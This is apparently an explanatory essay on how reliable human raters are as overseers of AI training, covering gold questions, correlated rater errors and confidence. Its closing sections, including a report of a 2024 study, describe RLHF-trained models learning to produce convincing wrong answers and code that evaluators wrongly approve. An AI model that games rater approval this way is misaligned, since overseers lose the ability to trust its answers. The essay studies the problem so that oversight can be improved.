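The calculation assumes that raters work the same way on gold questions and target tasks, but they may not if they can tell the two apart. PBS's *Inside Amazon's hidden science factory* describes surveys that check attention with questions such as "Have you ever had a fatal heart attack?" Researchers often recycle these questions, and experienced workers notice them at once. One worker said that the word "vacuum" was enough to identify a check. Honeypots can have the same problem. Hettiachchi and colleagues note that questions from a small gold pool reappear and workers flag them.

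Checco and colleagues designed an attack that identifies gold questions, even when they look exactly like the other tasks, by counting how often each task appears. A company may need only three ratings of each ordinary task, but it shows the same small set of gold questions to everyone. Colluding raters install a browser plug-in that turns each task into a short code and sends the code to a shared server. Similar tasks get similar codes, so the server can count repeats without storing the tasks' content. The plug-in then marks unusually frequent tasks as probable gold questions for the next rater. For a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks and 100 gold questions, the researchers calculated that the plug-in would recognise more than 99.9% of the gold questions once 50 raters had used it.

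They then replayed the logs of two real jobs in which people had classified sentences from political texts. All the simulated raters used the plug-in, and once it had gathered enough data, they spent time only on the marked questions. Their average gold accuracy stayed above 70%, the level below which the platform would have rejected them. In the larger job, with 76,183 ratings, gold accuracy fell by about 4% while the time spent fell by half. In some versions of the smaller job, raters needed only a fifth of the original time. Their answers to the unmarked tasks would have been worthless, with little effect on their gold scores. This is the worst case because it assumes that every rater colludes. If only one in ten did, the time saved would be negligible.

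Real people behaved better in an experiment with 244 workers from 46 countries, who read customer reviews of clothes and shoes and decided whether each mentioned a problem with size, a problem with fit, or neither. One question in five was a gold question. The plug-in marked every gold question for one group, marked only some of them for another, and was switched off for a control group. Workers who saw every gold question marked spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, they got 92% of the ordinary questions right, compared with 64% in the control group. The researchers suggest that people worked better without the stress of hidden tests. Workers who saw only some gold questions marked performed about as well as the control group.

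The control group was right on 81.9% of gold questions and 65.9% of the rest. This can't be because the gold questions were easier, since in a pilot they were harder, with an average accuracy of 80.4% against 89.7% for the rest. Raters might have tried harder on questions they suspected were tests. However, the paper also gives the control group's average accuracy per page as 79.4%, which is hard to reconcile with 65.9% on ordinary questions, because those made up four-fifths of each page. The gap between gold and ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence for this explanation.

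Defences against the attack are limited. When the researchers changed the simulation so that the job always showed the least-used gold question, accuracy changed by less than 2.5%. Programmatic gold that never repeats would be better, but the questions have to differ enough from one another to get different codes. Developers can also look for raters who rush through ordinary tasks, but raters could evade this check by working on several tasks at once, and honest raters who are fast might fail it.

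### Raters who use AI assistants

A rater who gives every question to an AI model can pass the test questions without knowing which ones they are. The model will usually answer these easier questions correctly and make most of its mistakes on the hard tasks, where there is no answer key to reveal them.

People who rate AI output do use AI for the job, although it is usually against the rules. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI's models. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three shared what they presented as their own termination letter. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which hired two of the three, told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately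 removes anyone it catches using them.

In the checks Cox describes, people who review other contractors' work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. One internal document forbids them to use automatic AI detectors because these are unreliable, and tells them to judge the overall pattern instead. That may work when a contractor has to write a critique, but a rater who only clicks on the better of two responses leaves no wording to inspect.

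Estimates of how many crowd workers use AI vary widely, partly by platform. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on AI to produce text, and a later survey in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using it for open-ended questions. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older website for small paid jobs, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of Prolific participants and 84% of MTurk participants as using AI.

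In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents that fill in whole surveys by themselves. They first tried their detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% of whom failed at least one of the five best tests. Across seven online platforms, that failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. The researchers warn that these tests may miss people who write their own answers with some help from AI. A developer would find such people harder to catch among raters than fully automated agents.

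Ordinary attention checks offer little protection. Zhang and colleagues report that the AI agent in Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) gave coherent answers and passed his attention checks. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) found a similar pattern in a study of errors in AI-written summaries. Two AI models, Gemma3 and o3-mini, passed a check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% of the crowd workers did. The models were weaker on subtler errors, and Gemma3 would have understated the kind of error that mattered most to the business. The study can't show precisely how much worse the models were on the subtle errors, because the human ratings were so poor that the researchers decided crowd workers were unsuited to the task.

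If the raters in the Google DeepMind study of fact-checking had copied the AI fact-checker, their majority verdict would have scored about ten points higher on a test made of sentences where the AI was confident, and about eleven points lower on the other sentences. Gold questions that a reward model picked because it was certain of the answers could have the same weakness, since another AI model would probably find them easy too.

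### Work outside a rater's expertise

A gold score can also mislead if the developer gives a rater work in a different field. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report about GlobalLogic, whose contractors rate Gemini's responses. The contractors could previously skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to the report, Google had told GlobalLogic that contractors should no longer skip prompts that need specialised knowledge, but should "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. One contractor replied that they had thought skipping was meant to pass the task to somebody better.

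Google answered that raters comment on style, format and other factors as well as content. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

A doctor can judge the formatting of a legal answer but may be less able to judge its factual accuracy. When raters can skip tasks, they remove many of the ones they find hardest, and the tasks they keep are closer to what a test in their field measures. If skipping isn't allowed, a doctor who scored 92% on medical questions with known answers also has to rate legal answers, and the 92% doesn't show how accurate those ratings are. Raters' notes help only if whoever combines the ratings takes them into account.

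### When the answer key is wrong

Writing more hard questions with known answers would make the test more like the tasks raters actually do. But the answer keys would contain more mistakes, because experts also struggle with hard questions.

Disagreement among raters suggests how unreliable an answer key can be. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 40 people judged the safety of each of 990 conversations with a chatbot. On around a quarter of the conversations, the raters were nearly evenly divided, with 15 to 25 votes on either side. Most projects collect only three to five ratings per item. If a large group is evenly split, three people picked at random will still all agree about one time in four, and which answer they agree on is a matter of chance. A developer who sees their unanimous verdict might well use it as a gold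 answer.

The raters weren't consistent with themselves either. Nineteen of them took part again four months later, and 11 of those contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times. Judgments about safety depend partly on values, so some of these conversations may have no correct answer. The study is therefore better evidence that answer keys are unreliable on contested questions than that they are wrong on hard factual ones.

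Mistakes in the key can push gold accuracy in either direction. Take questions with two options, a rater who is right on a share *a* of them, and a key that is wrong on a share *e*. If the two make unrelated mistakes,

gold accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

A rater who is right on 90% of the questions scores only 74% if the answer key is wrong 20% of the time. The developer may notice that good raters keep missing certain questions and remove them as ambiguous. Some of those questions will have wrong answers in the key, but others will just be hard, and removing those makes the test easier again.

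If the key comes from the raters themselves, their scores can be too high. When three raters with an average accuracy of 80% agree, the Google application's formula gives a 1 − (1 − 0.8)³ = 99.2% chance that they are right. But in the filtering example, raters are right on only 40% of the hard tasks. If those tasks have two options, all three raters will pick the correct answer 6.4% of the time and the wrong answer 21.6% of the time, so more than three-quarters of the hard tasks that enter the gold set by unanimous vote would have the wrong key. With the easy tasks included, about 7% of the keys would be wrong, compared with the 0.8% that the formula implies. A wrong key gives a point to raters who repeat the common mistake and takes one from a rater who knows the right answer.

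### Gold questions for difficult recognition tasks

In *Generating Gold Questions for Difficult Visual Recognition Tasks*, Larlus, Perronnin and colleagues designed gold questions specifically for hard tasks. They used photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, a computer vision program picked the five most likely species, and raters on MTurk chose one of them or "none". The five species often look alike, so honest raters frequently get the answer wrong. A randomly chosen photograph would therefore be a poor way to catch raters who aren't trying.

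The researchers made gold questions easier in two ways. They chose the correct species from the ten with the most Google search results, assuming that more people would recognise a popular species such as a cardinal or a mallard. They chose the wrong options from the ten species least like the correct one, based on a list of 312 attributes. Each job contained one gold question and two real ones in random order.

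Raters got 78.3% of the gold questions right and 42.5% of the real ones, so using the first figure to estimate the second would overstate accuracy by about 36 points. A correct answer to the gold question also predicted little about the other answers in the same job. When raters got the gold question right, they were right on 43.4% of the real photographs, compared with 39.4% when they got it wrong. The researchers take this small difference as a sign that few people had spotted the gold question and neglected the rest.

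The method is still useful for detecting raters who don't try. A rater who clicks at random among six options gets a gold question right about one time in six, so a few such questions would expose them. One contractor told Cox that they sometimes chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. Gold questions are good for catching both, as long as the rater doesn't recognise the questions.

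The same method might also help measure skill. Larger pools of species give less familiar birds and more similar wrong options, so a developer could make sets of gold questions at several levels of difficulty and measure how quickly accuracy falls as difficulty rises. Larlus and colleagues used a pool size of ten throughout, so their experiment does not show whether extending such a curve would give the 42.5%. They also had photographs with known species and a ready-made list of attributes for comparing the species. A developer who needs ratings of long mathematical arguments would first have to find another way to make a question slightly harder while still being sure of the answer.

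## What changes when raters make the same mistakes?

The raters who identified only 42.5% of the real bird photographs correctly might still have done well as a group, depending on whether they made the same mistakes. Each photograph had six possible answers. If raters had spread their mistakes evenly over the five wrong ones, each wrong answer would have received about 11.5% of the votes, and the most common answer would nearly always have been correct. If everyone who was wrong had picked the same lookalike species, that species would have received 57.5% of the votes, and the most common answer would have been wrong, even with the same individual accuracy.

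Random errors, such as misclicks, are independent across raters, so they tend to cancel when a developer combines many ratings. A systematic error is one that most raters make in the same direction on a given kind of task, as when the students all guessed too low on household prices, so averaging doesn't remove it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists possible causes, including limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. Another possible cause is confirmation bias, which Recchia, Mangat and colleagues examine in *Confirmation Bias* as a problem for people who oversee AI.

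### More raters can make the answer worse

Suppose that a task has two options and a developer takes the majority answer of five raters. If each rater has a chance *p* of being right on that task, and their mistakes on it are independent, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

The majority is right 84% of the time when *p* = 70% but only 32% of the time when *p* = 40%, so in the second case the developer would have done better to ask one person. The last column of the table shows a collection in which 80% of the tasks are the easier kind and 20% are the harder kind.

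| Raters per task | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 73% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 82% |

Most of the harder tasks now have the wrong answer. With a very large number of raters, all the harder tasks would, and overall accuracy would settle at 80%. A developer who looked only at the last column would miss this and conclude that paying for more raters works.

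These raters do not influence one another, but their mistakes still coincide across the mixed collection. If one rater gets a task wrong, the chance that it is one of the harder tasks rises from 20% to 33%, so the next rater is more likely to get it wrong too. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post about using human judgments to supervise AI, argues that asking often enough can overcome noise in people's answers, but that the only way around a systematic error on a question is to ask different questions.

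### Confidence follows the majority

Raters might at least feel less sure when they are wrong. If so, a developer could trust the confident answers and send the others to an expert. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), by the psychologist Asher Koriat, tested whether confidence indicates accuracy. Forty-one students answered 105 two-option general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat deliberately included questions that tempt people into the wrong answer.

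On 35 of the questions, at least 28 of the 41 students chose the correct answer. On these questions, students were more confident when they were right, with an average correlation of +0.47 between confidence and accuracy. On 13 other questions, at least 28 students chose the wrong answer, and the correlation was −0.24, so students were more confident when they were wrong. They answered only 22.9% of these questions correctly, but their average confidence was 69.2%. On the remaining 57 questions, which had no clear majority, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy.

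Speed and consistency were just as misleading. On the 13 questions, students chose wrong answers faster than correct ones, and when they retook the whole test after a short break, they were more likely to repeat a wrong answer than a correct one. Koriat found the same pattern in the stronger half of the students, who got 63.4% of all the questions right, and the weaker half, who got 52.8%.

Koriat proposes in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012) that people answer by recalling a few clues from a pool they largely share with others, and that they feel confident when those clues agree, whether or not the clues are any good. Suppose that 70% of the clues people associate with a question point to the wrong answer, and that each person recalls five at random and follows the majority. By the same arithmetic as before, 84% of people will choose the wrong answer. Of these,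 63% will have at least four clues that agree, compared with 19% of the people who choose correctly. The people who are wrong will therefore tend to feel more confident.

### Following the more confident person

If two raters disagree, a developer could take the more confident rater's answer. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this rule on people who had worked alone, pairing them only for the analysis. Some people give high confidence ratings to everything, so Koriat first put everyone's ratings on a common scale, then took the more confident answer in each pair for each item.

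In the first study, 19 pairs looked for the odd one out in brief visual displays. Koriat picked the displays at random, without trying to mislead anyone. The more confident of each pair's two answers was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better partner, and adding a third person raised the figure to 71.9%.

In another study, Koriat showed participants pictures of two irregular lines or two shapes and asked which line was longer or which shape was larger. This time, the set included many pictures that fool most people.

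| Pictures | Better partner | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right | 82.5% | 85.9% | 79.2% |
| Most people wrong | 26.6% | 19.9% | 31.9% |

On the misleading pictures, following the less confident person worked best. Following the more confident person was worse than always following the same partner, whichever partner that was. But a developer can use this only if they know in advance which tasks are misleading. Choosing better raters would also have helped little, because the better partners were right on 26.6% of the misleading pictures and the weaker ones on 25.2%.

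Asking the same person twice adds even less than asking a second person. When participants judged the same pictures again a week later, their two sets of decisions had a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.02 between two different people. On the pictures most people got right, the more confident answer was more accurate than the less confident one by 6.6 points when the answers came from two people, and by 2.7 points when they came from one person on two occasions.

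Discussion between raters can reinforce a shared mistake. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), Koriat had 40 pairs of students judge pictures of lines separately and then agree on an answer. On the misleading pictures, individuals were right 33% of the time, and the joint answers were significantly less accurate. Discussion improved the answers on the other pictures, so overall accuracy barely changed (57.7% before and 57.2% after). When pairs reached a wrong answer on a misleading picture, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%.

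Part of the reason is that two people who make the same mistake have no disagreement to discuss. The partners already agreed in about two-thirds of cases. In those cases they always kept their answer, and their confidence rose from 75% to 83%. When they disagreed, they chose the more confident partner's answer about 58% of the time. Koriat found the same pattern with another 40 pairs and statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida", which most people wrongly believe.

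People rating AI output may be better able to persuade each other than people judging which of two wiggly lines is longer. Koriat cites a 2014 study by Trouche and colleagues in which people solving reasoning problems often adopted the correct answer once someone in the group had it, even if that person was less confident than the others. A rater can point to the faulty step in a proof, but it is hard to show by argument that one line is longer than another. Discussion should therefore help more when at least one rater has found a flaw and can demonstrate it.

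UK AISI lists three possible improvements to AI training: weighting ratings by confidence, pooling ratings, and letting raters talk to each other first. Koriat's results suggest that all three could help on most tasks but make ratings less accurate on tasks that mislead most raters. Average accuracy over all tasks could hide this harm.

### Are people more overconfident on hard questions?

Koriat's students were far too confident on the misleading questions, and many earlier experiments had found a milder version of the same problem. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, trace it to a 1977 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. People in that study were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. *The trouble with overconfidence*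 (2008) describes how people similarly overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

Some of the hard-easy effect is arithmetic. Researchers measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers. Suppose a rater always reports 75% confidence and is right 75% of the time in the long run. If they happen to get 70% right on one test, they look overconfident by five points, and if they get 80% right on the next, they look underconfident by five. Merkle's *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* shows mathematically that almost any rater will produce the effect under realistic conditions, even one whose confidence in every answer is exactly right. So the effect alone doesn't prove that people misjudge hard questions.

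Juslin and colleagues also object to how researchers choose their questions. People who write quizzes like surprising facts. Guessing that a country's most famous city is its capital works for many countries, but not for Australia. A quiz full of such exceptions makes people look overconfident, even though the same rule of thumb would work well elsewhere.

To test this, Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from questions drawn at random from a defined group, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both. Accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence shrank from nine points to one. The random questions were easier, which could explain some of the difference. But when Juslin and colleagues compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, 65% on average, overconfidence was still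 ten points on the selected questions and five on the random ones.

The objection also applies to Koriat's experiments, because Koriat sought out misleading questions. Koriat accepts that the overall link between confidence and accuracy in the 2008 study is therefore a poor guide to everyday life. The results for the misleading questions themselves are harder to dismiss. Even if only 1% of a developer's target tasks mislead most raters, the raters are still likely to be confidently wrong on that 1%. Such tasks are too common in a quiz full of trick questions and too rare among gold questions that a developer has filtered for agreement.

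The share of misleading tasks can also change after a developer has measured it. UK AISI considers a setup in which AI systems debate and people answer the questions that decide the debate. People might be wrong on very few of the questions they normally see, but the debaters could steer the debate towards the ones they get wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Developers without an answer key sometimes estimate accuracy from how often raters agree. The Dawid-Skene model can do this, but the idea is easier to see with two equally accurate raters and tasks with two options. If each rater is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

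agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Two raters who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of tasks. Working backwards from an observed agreement rate,

*p* = ½ + ½√(2 × agreement − 1).

Raters who are each wrong 90% of the time would also agree on 82% of tasks, so agreement can't show whether raters are usually right or usually wrong. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) deals with this by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong on average.

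With three raters, the method works even if their accuracies differ. Let *e*ᵢ and *e*ⱼ be the error rates of two raters and *e*ᵢⱼ the share of tasks that both get wrong. Then

agreement = 1 − *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ + 2*e*ᵢⱼ.

If mistakes are independent, *e*ᵢⱼ is *e*ᵢ × *e*ⱼ. As *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) notes, three raters provide three agreement rates, which is enough to find three error rates. For example, if raters have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of tasks. One can recover all three accuracies exactly from those figures by assuming that the raters are mostly right. Without independence, each pair's share of joint mistakes is also unknown, so there are six unknowns and only three agreement rates.

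### How shared mistakes defeat the method

Suppose that raters err independently 5% of the time on 80% of the tasks, and that all of them give the same wrong answer on the other 20%. Two raters then agree on

0.8 × (0.95² + 0.05²) + 0.2 = 92.4%

of the tasks. The formula turns this into an accuracy of 96%. Their actual accuracy is 0.8 × 95% = 76%.

If the unanimous answers on the 20% had been correct, accuracy would have been 76% + 20% = 96%, but the ratings would not have changed. It is therefore impossible to distinguish these two situations from the ratings alone. Hiring more raters doesn't help if they make the same mistake.

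Shared mistakes can make raters seem more accurate because they increase agreement. The raters agree on 90.5% of the ordinary tasks and on all of the misleading ones. If a developer tested them only on ordinary tasks and then gave them the full mixture, agreement would rise to 92.4% while accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

Agreement does put an upper limit on accuracy. Two raters agree whenever both are right. Unless one rater is less likely to be right when the other is, both are right on at least *p*² of the tasks, so *p* can't be higher than the square root of the agreement rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a version of this for the average accuracy of any number of raters. In the example, the limit is √0.924, or 96.1%, so the formula's estimate of 96% is almost the highest accuracy possible. Raters who agree often can be good or bad, but two equally accurate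 raters who agree on only 70% of tasks can't be right more than 84% of the time.

Some tests can detect shared mistakes without an answer key, but they catch only some kinds. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses four classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), estimates their accuracy from each possible group of three, and checks whether the estimates contradict one another. In its experiments, contradictions were associated with strongly correlated mistakes. The same test might reveal that two raters out of four are copying each other. In the example above, though, every group of three behaves the same way, so the estimates would all match and all be wrong.

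Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate several diagnostic tests without a definitive one to compare them with. The tests may make the same mistakes because they measure the same substance, or because they all miss mild cases. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, found that standard checks of model fit don't reliably reveal the problem. Some models allow for shared mistakes, and Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, tested one family of these on simulated data. But the analyst needs to know which tests tend to fail together, and *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends working this out in advance from how the tests operate. For raters, that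 would mean asking whether they had the same training, followed the same guidelines or used the same AI assistant.

### What happened when researchers had the true answers

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) discusses two cases in which researchers could compare estimates of this kind with the truth. In one, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about bad grades, and the researchers had the university's records. In the other, 666 people took three tests for hearing loss, and a more reliable test showed who had it. A missed case is a bad grade that a graduate did not report, or a hearing loss that a test did not detect.

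| Question or test | Missed cases, estimated | Missed cases, actual | False alarms, estimated | False alarms, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades, question 1 | 2.1% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Grades, question 2 | 45.1% | 59.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Grades, question 3 | 1.2% | 25.0% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Hearing, test 1 | 15.9% | 33.6% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| Hearing, test 2 | 23.8% | 37.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
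| Hearing, test 3 | 10.2% | 24.9% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

Eleven of the 12 estimates were too low, and the other was only 0.3 points too high. The worst estimates were for the first and third questions about grades. Graduates who hid or forgot a bad grade when answering one question presumably did the same on the other, so their answers matched and the method counted them as correct.

Spencer explains the bias with a result Uebersax published in 1988. The method divides the cases into the two groups that best fit the answers, and the analyst treats those groups as the truth. Under fairly general conditions, the error rates measured against these groups can't be higher than the real ones, apart from chance variation.

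### What evidence would expose the mistake

The university's records exposed the problem because they didn't depend on what graduates remembered or were willing to admit. Any source of answers that doesn't share the raters' mistakes can do the same for rating work, such as running a piece of code or asking an expert whom the task doesn't mislead.

A few expert checks can be enough to reveal shared mistakes. In the example with 76% accuracy, about 22% of the answers on which two raters agree are wrong. If the raters really were 96% accurate and their mistakes were independent, only about 0.2% of these answers would be wrong. At the 22% error rate, an expert who checked 20 of them at random would expect to find about four mistakes and would have less than a 1% chance of finding none.

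The expert also has to check answers on which the raters agree. To save money, a developer might send the expert only the disputed tasks. In the example, the raters never disagree on the misleading tasks, so the expert would never see one. Even if the expert settled every dispute correctly, only about 80% of the final answers would be right.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more strongly correlated outputs than people do. If several copies of a model approve an answer, they may all be making the same mistake.

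### Gold questions that leave out misleading tasks

If the developer in the example writes gold questions only about the 80% of tasks that don't mislead people, the raters will score about 95%. A set of 5,000 questions would measure that 95% more precisely than a set of 50, but neither contains any evidence about the other 20%. With *m* for the share of target tasks that mislead most raters and *h* for the raters' accuracy on those tasks,

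target accuracy = (1 − *m*) × 95% + *m* × *h*.

The gold questions only show that raters are 95% accurate on tasks that aren't misleading. They don't show *m*, the share of target tasks that are misleading, or *h*, rater accuracy on those tasks. Because most raters get the misleading tasks wrong, *h* must be below 50%. If *m* is 20%, target accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 76% to almost 86%. If *m* is 50%, it could be as low as 47.5%.

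When the students in Koriat's pairs worked individually, they were right on 82% of the pictures chosen because most people get them right and 33% of those chosen because most people get them wrong, or 58% overall. A developer who had thrown out the second group as bad test questions would have estimated the students' accuracy at 82% instead of 58%.

Drawing gold questions at random from the target tasks avoids this, but the sample can still miss rare kinds of task. If 1% of the target tasks mislead most raters, the developer needs about 300 random questions for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An expert also has to write the answer key, because the raters' majority vote would be wrong on the misleading questions.

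## What happens when an AI is trained to win the rater's approval?

Even a random sample of target tasks describes only the tasks that existed when the developer drew it. If the developer trains an AI system on raters' judgments of its answers, the answers change, and rater accuracy measured before the training may no longer apply.

When an AI is trained to win raters' approval, that approval can become less reliable for two reasons. If the system moves on to harder problems and gets fewer of them right, a larger share of the answers that raters approve will be wrong, even if the raters are as accurate as before. Training can also teach the system to give wrong answers that raters accept, which lowers the raters' accuracy. A developer can correct for harder problems with simple arithmetic, but has to measure the raters' accuracy again if the system has learned to make convincing mistakes.

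### Harder problems, same accuracy

Suppose a rater approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the AI gets 30% of its problems right. Out of 10,000 answers, the rater approves 2,850 of the 3,000 right ones and 350 of the 7,000 wrong ones, so 89% of the approved answers are right.

Now the developer gives the AI much harder problems, and it gets only 3% right. The rater judges 95% of the answers correctly, as before, approving 285 of the 300 right answers and 485 of the 9,700 wrong ones. But only 37% of the approved answers are right.

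The rater approves 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, so approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19. If fewer than one in 20 of the AI's answers are right, most of the approved ones will be wrong. For 89% of approved answers to be right again on the harder problems, the rater would have to approve only about 0.4% of wrong answers. A developer would need hundreds of gold questions that show a wrong answer to see such a rater approve one or two.

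If the two approval rates are known and haven't changed, the developer can work out how many answers are right:

share right = (share approved − 5%) / (95% − 5%).

The rater approves 32% of the answers to the easier problems and 7.7% of the answers to the harder ones, so the developer estimates that 30% and 3% of the answers are right. The falling approval rate is itself a warning. But when right answers are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed rates at which the rater approves right and wrong answers. If the rater approves 6% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the same 7.7% approval rate means only 1.9% of the answers are right. Wrong answers to hard problems may well be harder to spot, so the developer shouldn't assume that the 5% rate holds for them.

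### Training can favour convincing mistakes

The 5% is an average over all kinds of wrong answer. Suppose that one wrong answer in 20 is convincing and the rater always approves it, while the others contain obvious mistakes and the rater always rejects them. Suppose also that after each round of training, the AI produces each kind of answer in proportion to how many of that kind the rater approved in the round before. If it starts with 30% right answers, the mix changes as follows:

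| Rounds of training | Right | Convincing but wrong | Obviously wrong | Approved by the rater | Rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.5% | 66.5% | 32% | 95% |
| 1 | 89% | 11% | 0% | 96% | 85% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 0% | 96% | 80% |
| 50 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 98% | 38% |

The first round helps a lot because it removes the obvious mistakes. After that, the rater approves every convincing mistake but only 95% of the right answers, so convincing mistakes gradually replace the right answers. The approval rate keeps rising while the answers get worse. The rater still treats each kind of answer as before, but a developer who used the formula above with the old rates would conclude that almost every answer was right.

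Real training is less extreme, because developers usually limit how far it can move a model from its starting point, and the model may also get better at the problems. But training for approval rewards anything raters respond to. UK AISI notes that people can judge whether to trust an expert partly from surface features such as tone and confidence, and a model can learn to sound confident whether or not it is right.

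Old gold questions won't reveal the change. If the developer made them from the AI's first answers, 95% of the flawed answers contain obvious mistakes, and the rater will keep scoring 95%. Gold questions made by inserting mistakes programmatically have the same weakness if training has already removed those kinds of mistakes from the AI's answers. The developer needs new gold questions based on the AI's current answers, with a key from someone who isn't fooled by them.

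### How far can the error rate rise?

There is a limit to how much a change in the mix can raise a rater's error rate. Let *p*(*x*) be how often an answer *x* occurred before training, *q*(*x*) how often it occurs afterwards, and *e*(*x*) the chance that the rater misjudges it, which is assumed to stay the same. If *ε* is the old error rate and *R* is the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), then

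new error rate = Σ *q*(*x*)*e*(*x*) ≤ *R* × Σ *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) = *Rε*.

After one round of training in the example, convincing mistakes are 3.1 times as common as before. No other kind of answer has grown by a larger factor, so the error rate can rise from 5% to at most 15.6%. It rises to 15.4%, close to that maximum, because training mainly adds answers that the rater approves, including all the mistakes the rater misses. A change in the mix of answers unrelated to the rater's weak points would raise the error rate far less.

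If the rater's error rate was 1% before training and training makes some answers 100 times as common, the upper limit on the new error rate is 100%, which rules nothing out. The old error rate sets no limit for answers that never occurred before training.

The ratio is also hard to measure because almost every long answer is unique. A developer has to sort answers into kinds, and the limit holds only if the rater's error rate within each kind stays the same. Sorting the example's answers into only "right" and "wrong" gives a largest ratio of 2.97 and a limit of 14.8%, below the true error rate of 15.4%. This sorting misses the growth in convincing wrong answers because wrong answers became rarer overall.

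A developer can keep the ratio low by selecting less aggressively. If an untrained model writes ten answers to each problem and a program returns the one raters would probably like best, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as before, so a 1% error rate can rise to at most 10%. Choosing from 100 answers would probably please raters more, but that limit would rise to 100% and no longer guarantee anything.

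### The 2024 experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training with a reward model. They compared the same models before and after RLHF on two kinds of task:

- In question answering, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, typically about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct.
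- In programming, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Evaluators had ten minutes and could run the program on test cases of their own.

For question answering, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses. In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its problem's two easiest tests, out of an average of 34.

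The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 students, and dropped ten from each group during a training phase with ten practice items.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgments that were wrong, before | All judgments that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
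| Questions, similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

(The paper calls the share of wrong answers approved the false positive rate. In the terms used earlier, it is 100% minus the true-positive rate.)

Evaluators also approved more answers overall, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points, but the models' accuracy barely improved. Harder problems can't explain the change in how often evaluators approved wrong answers, because that rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

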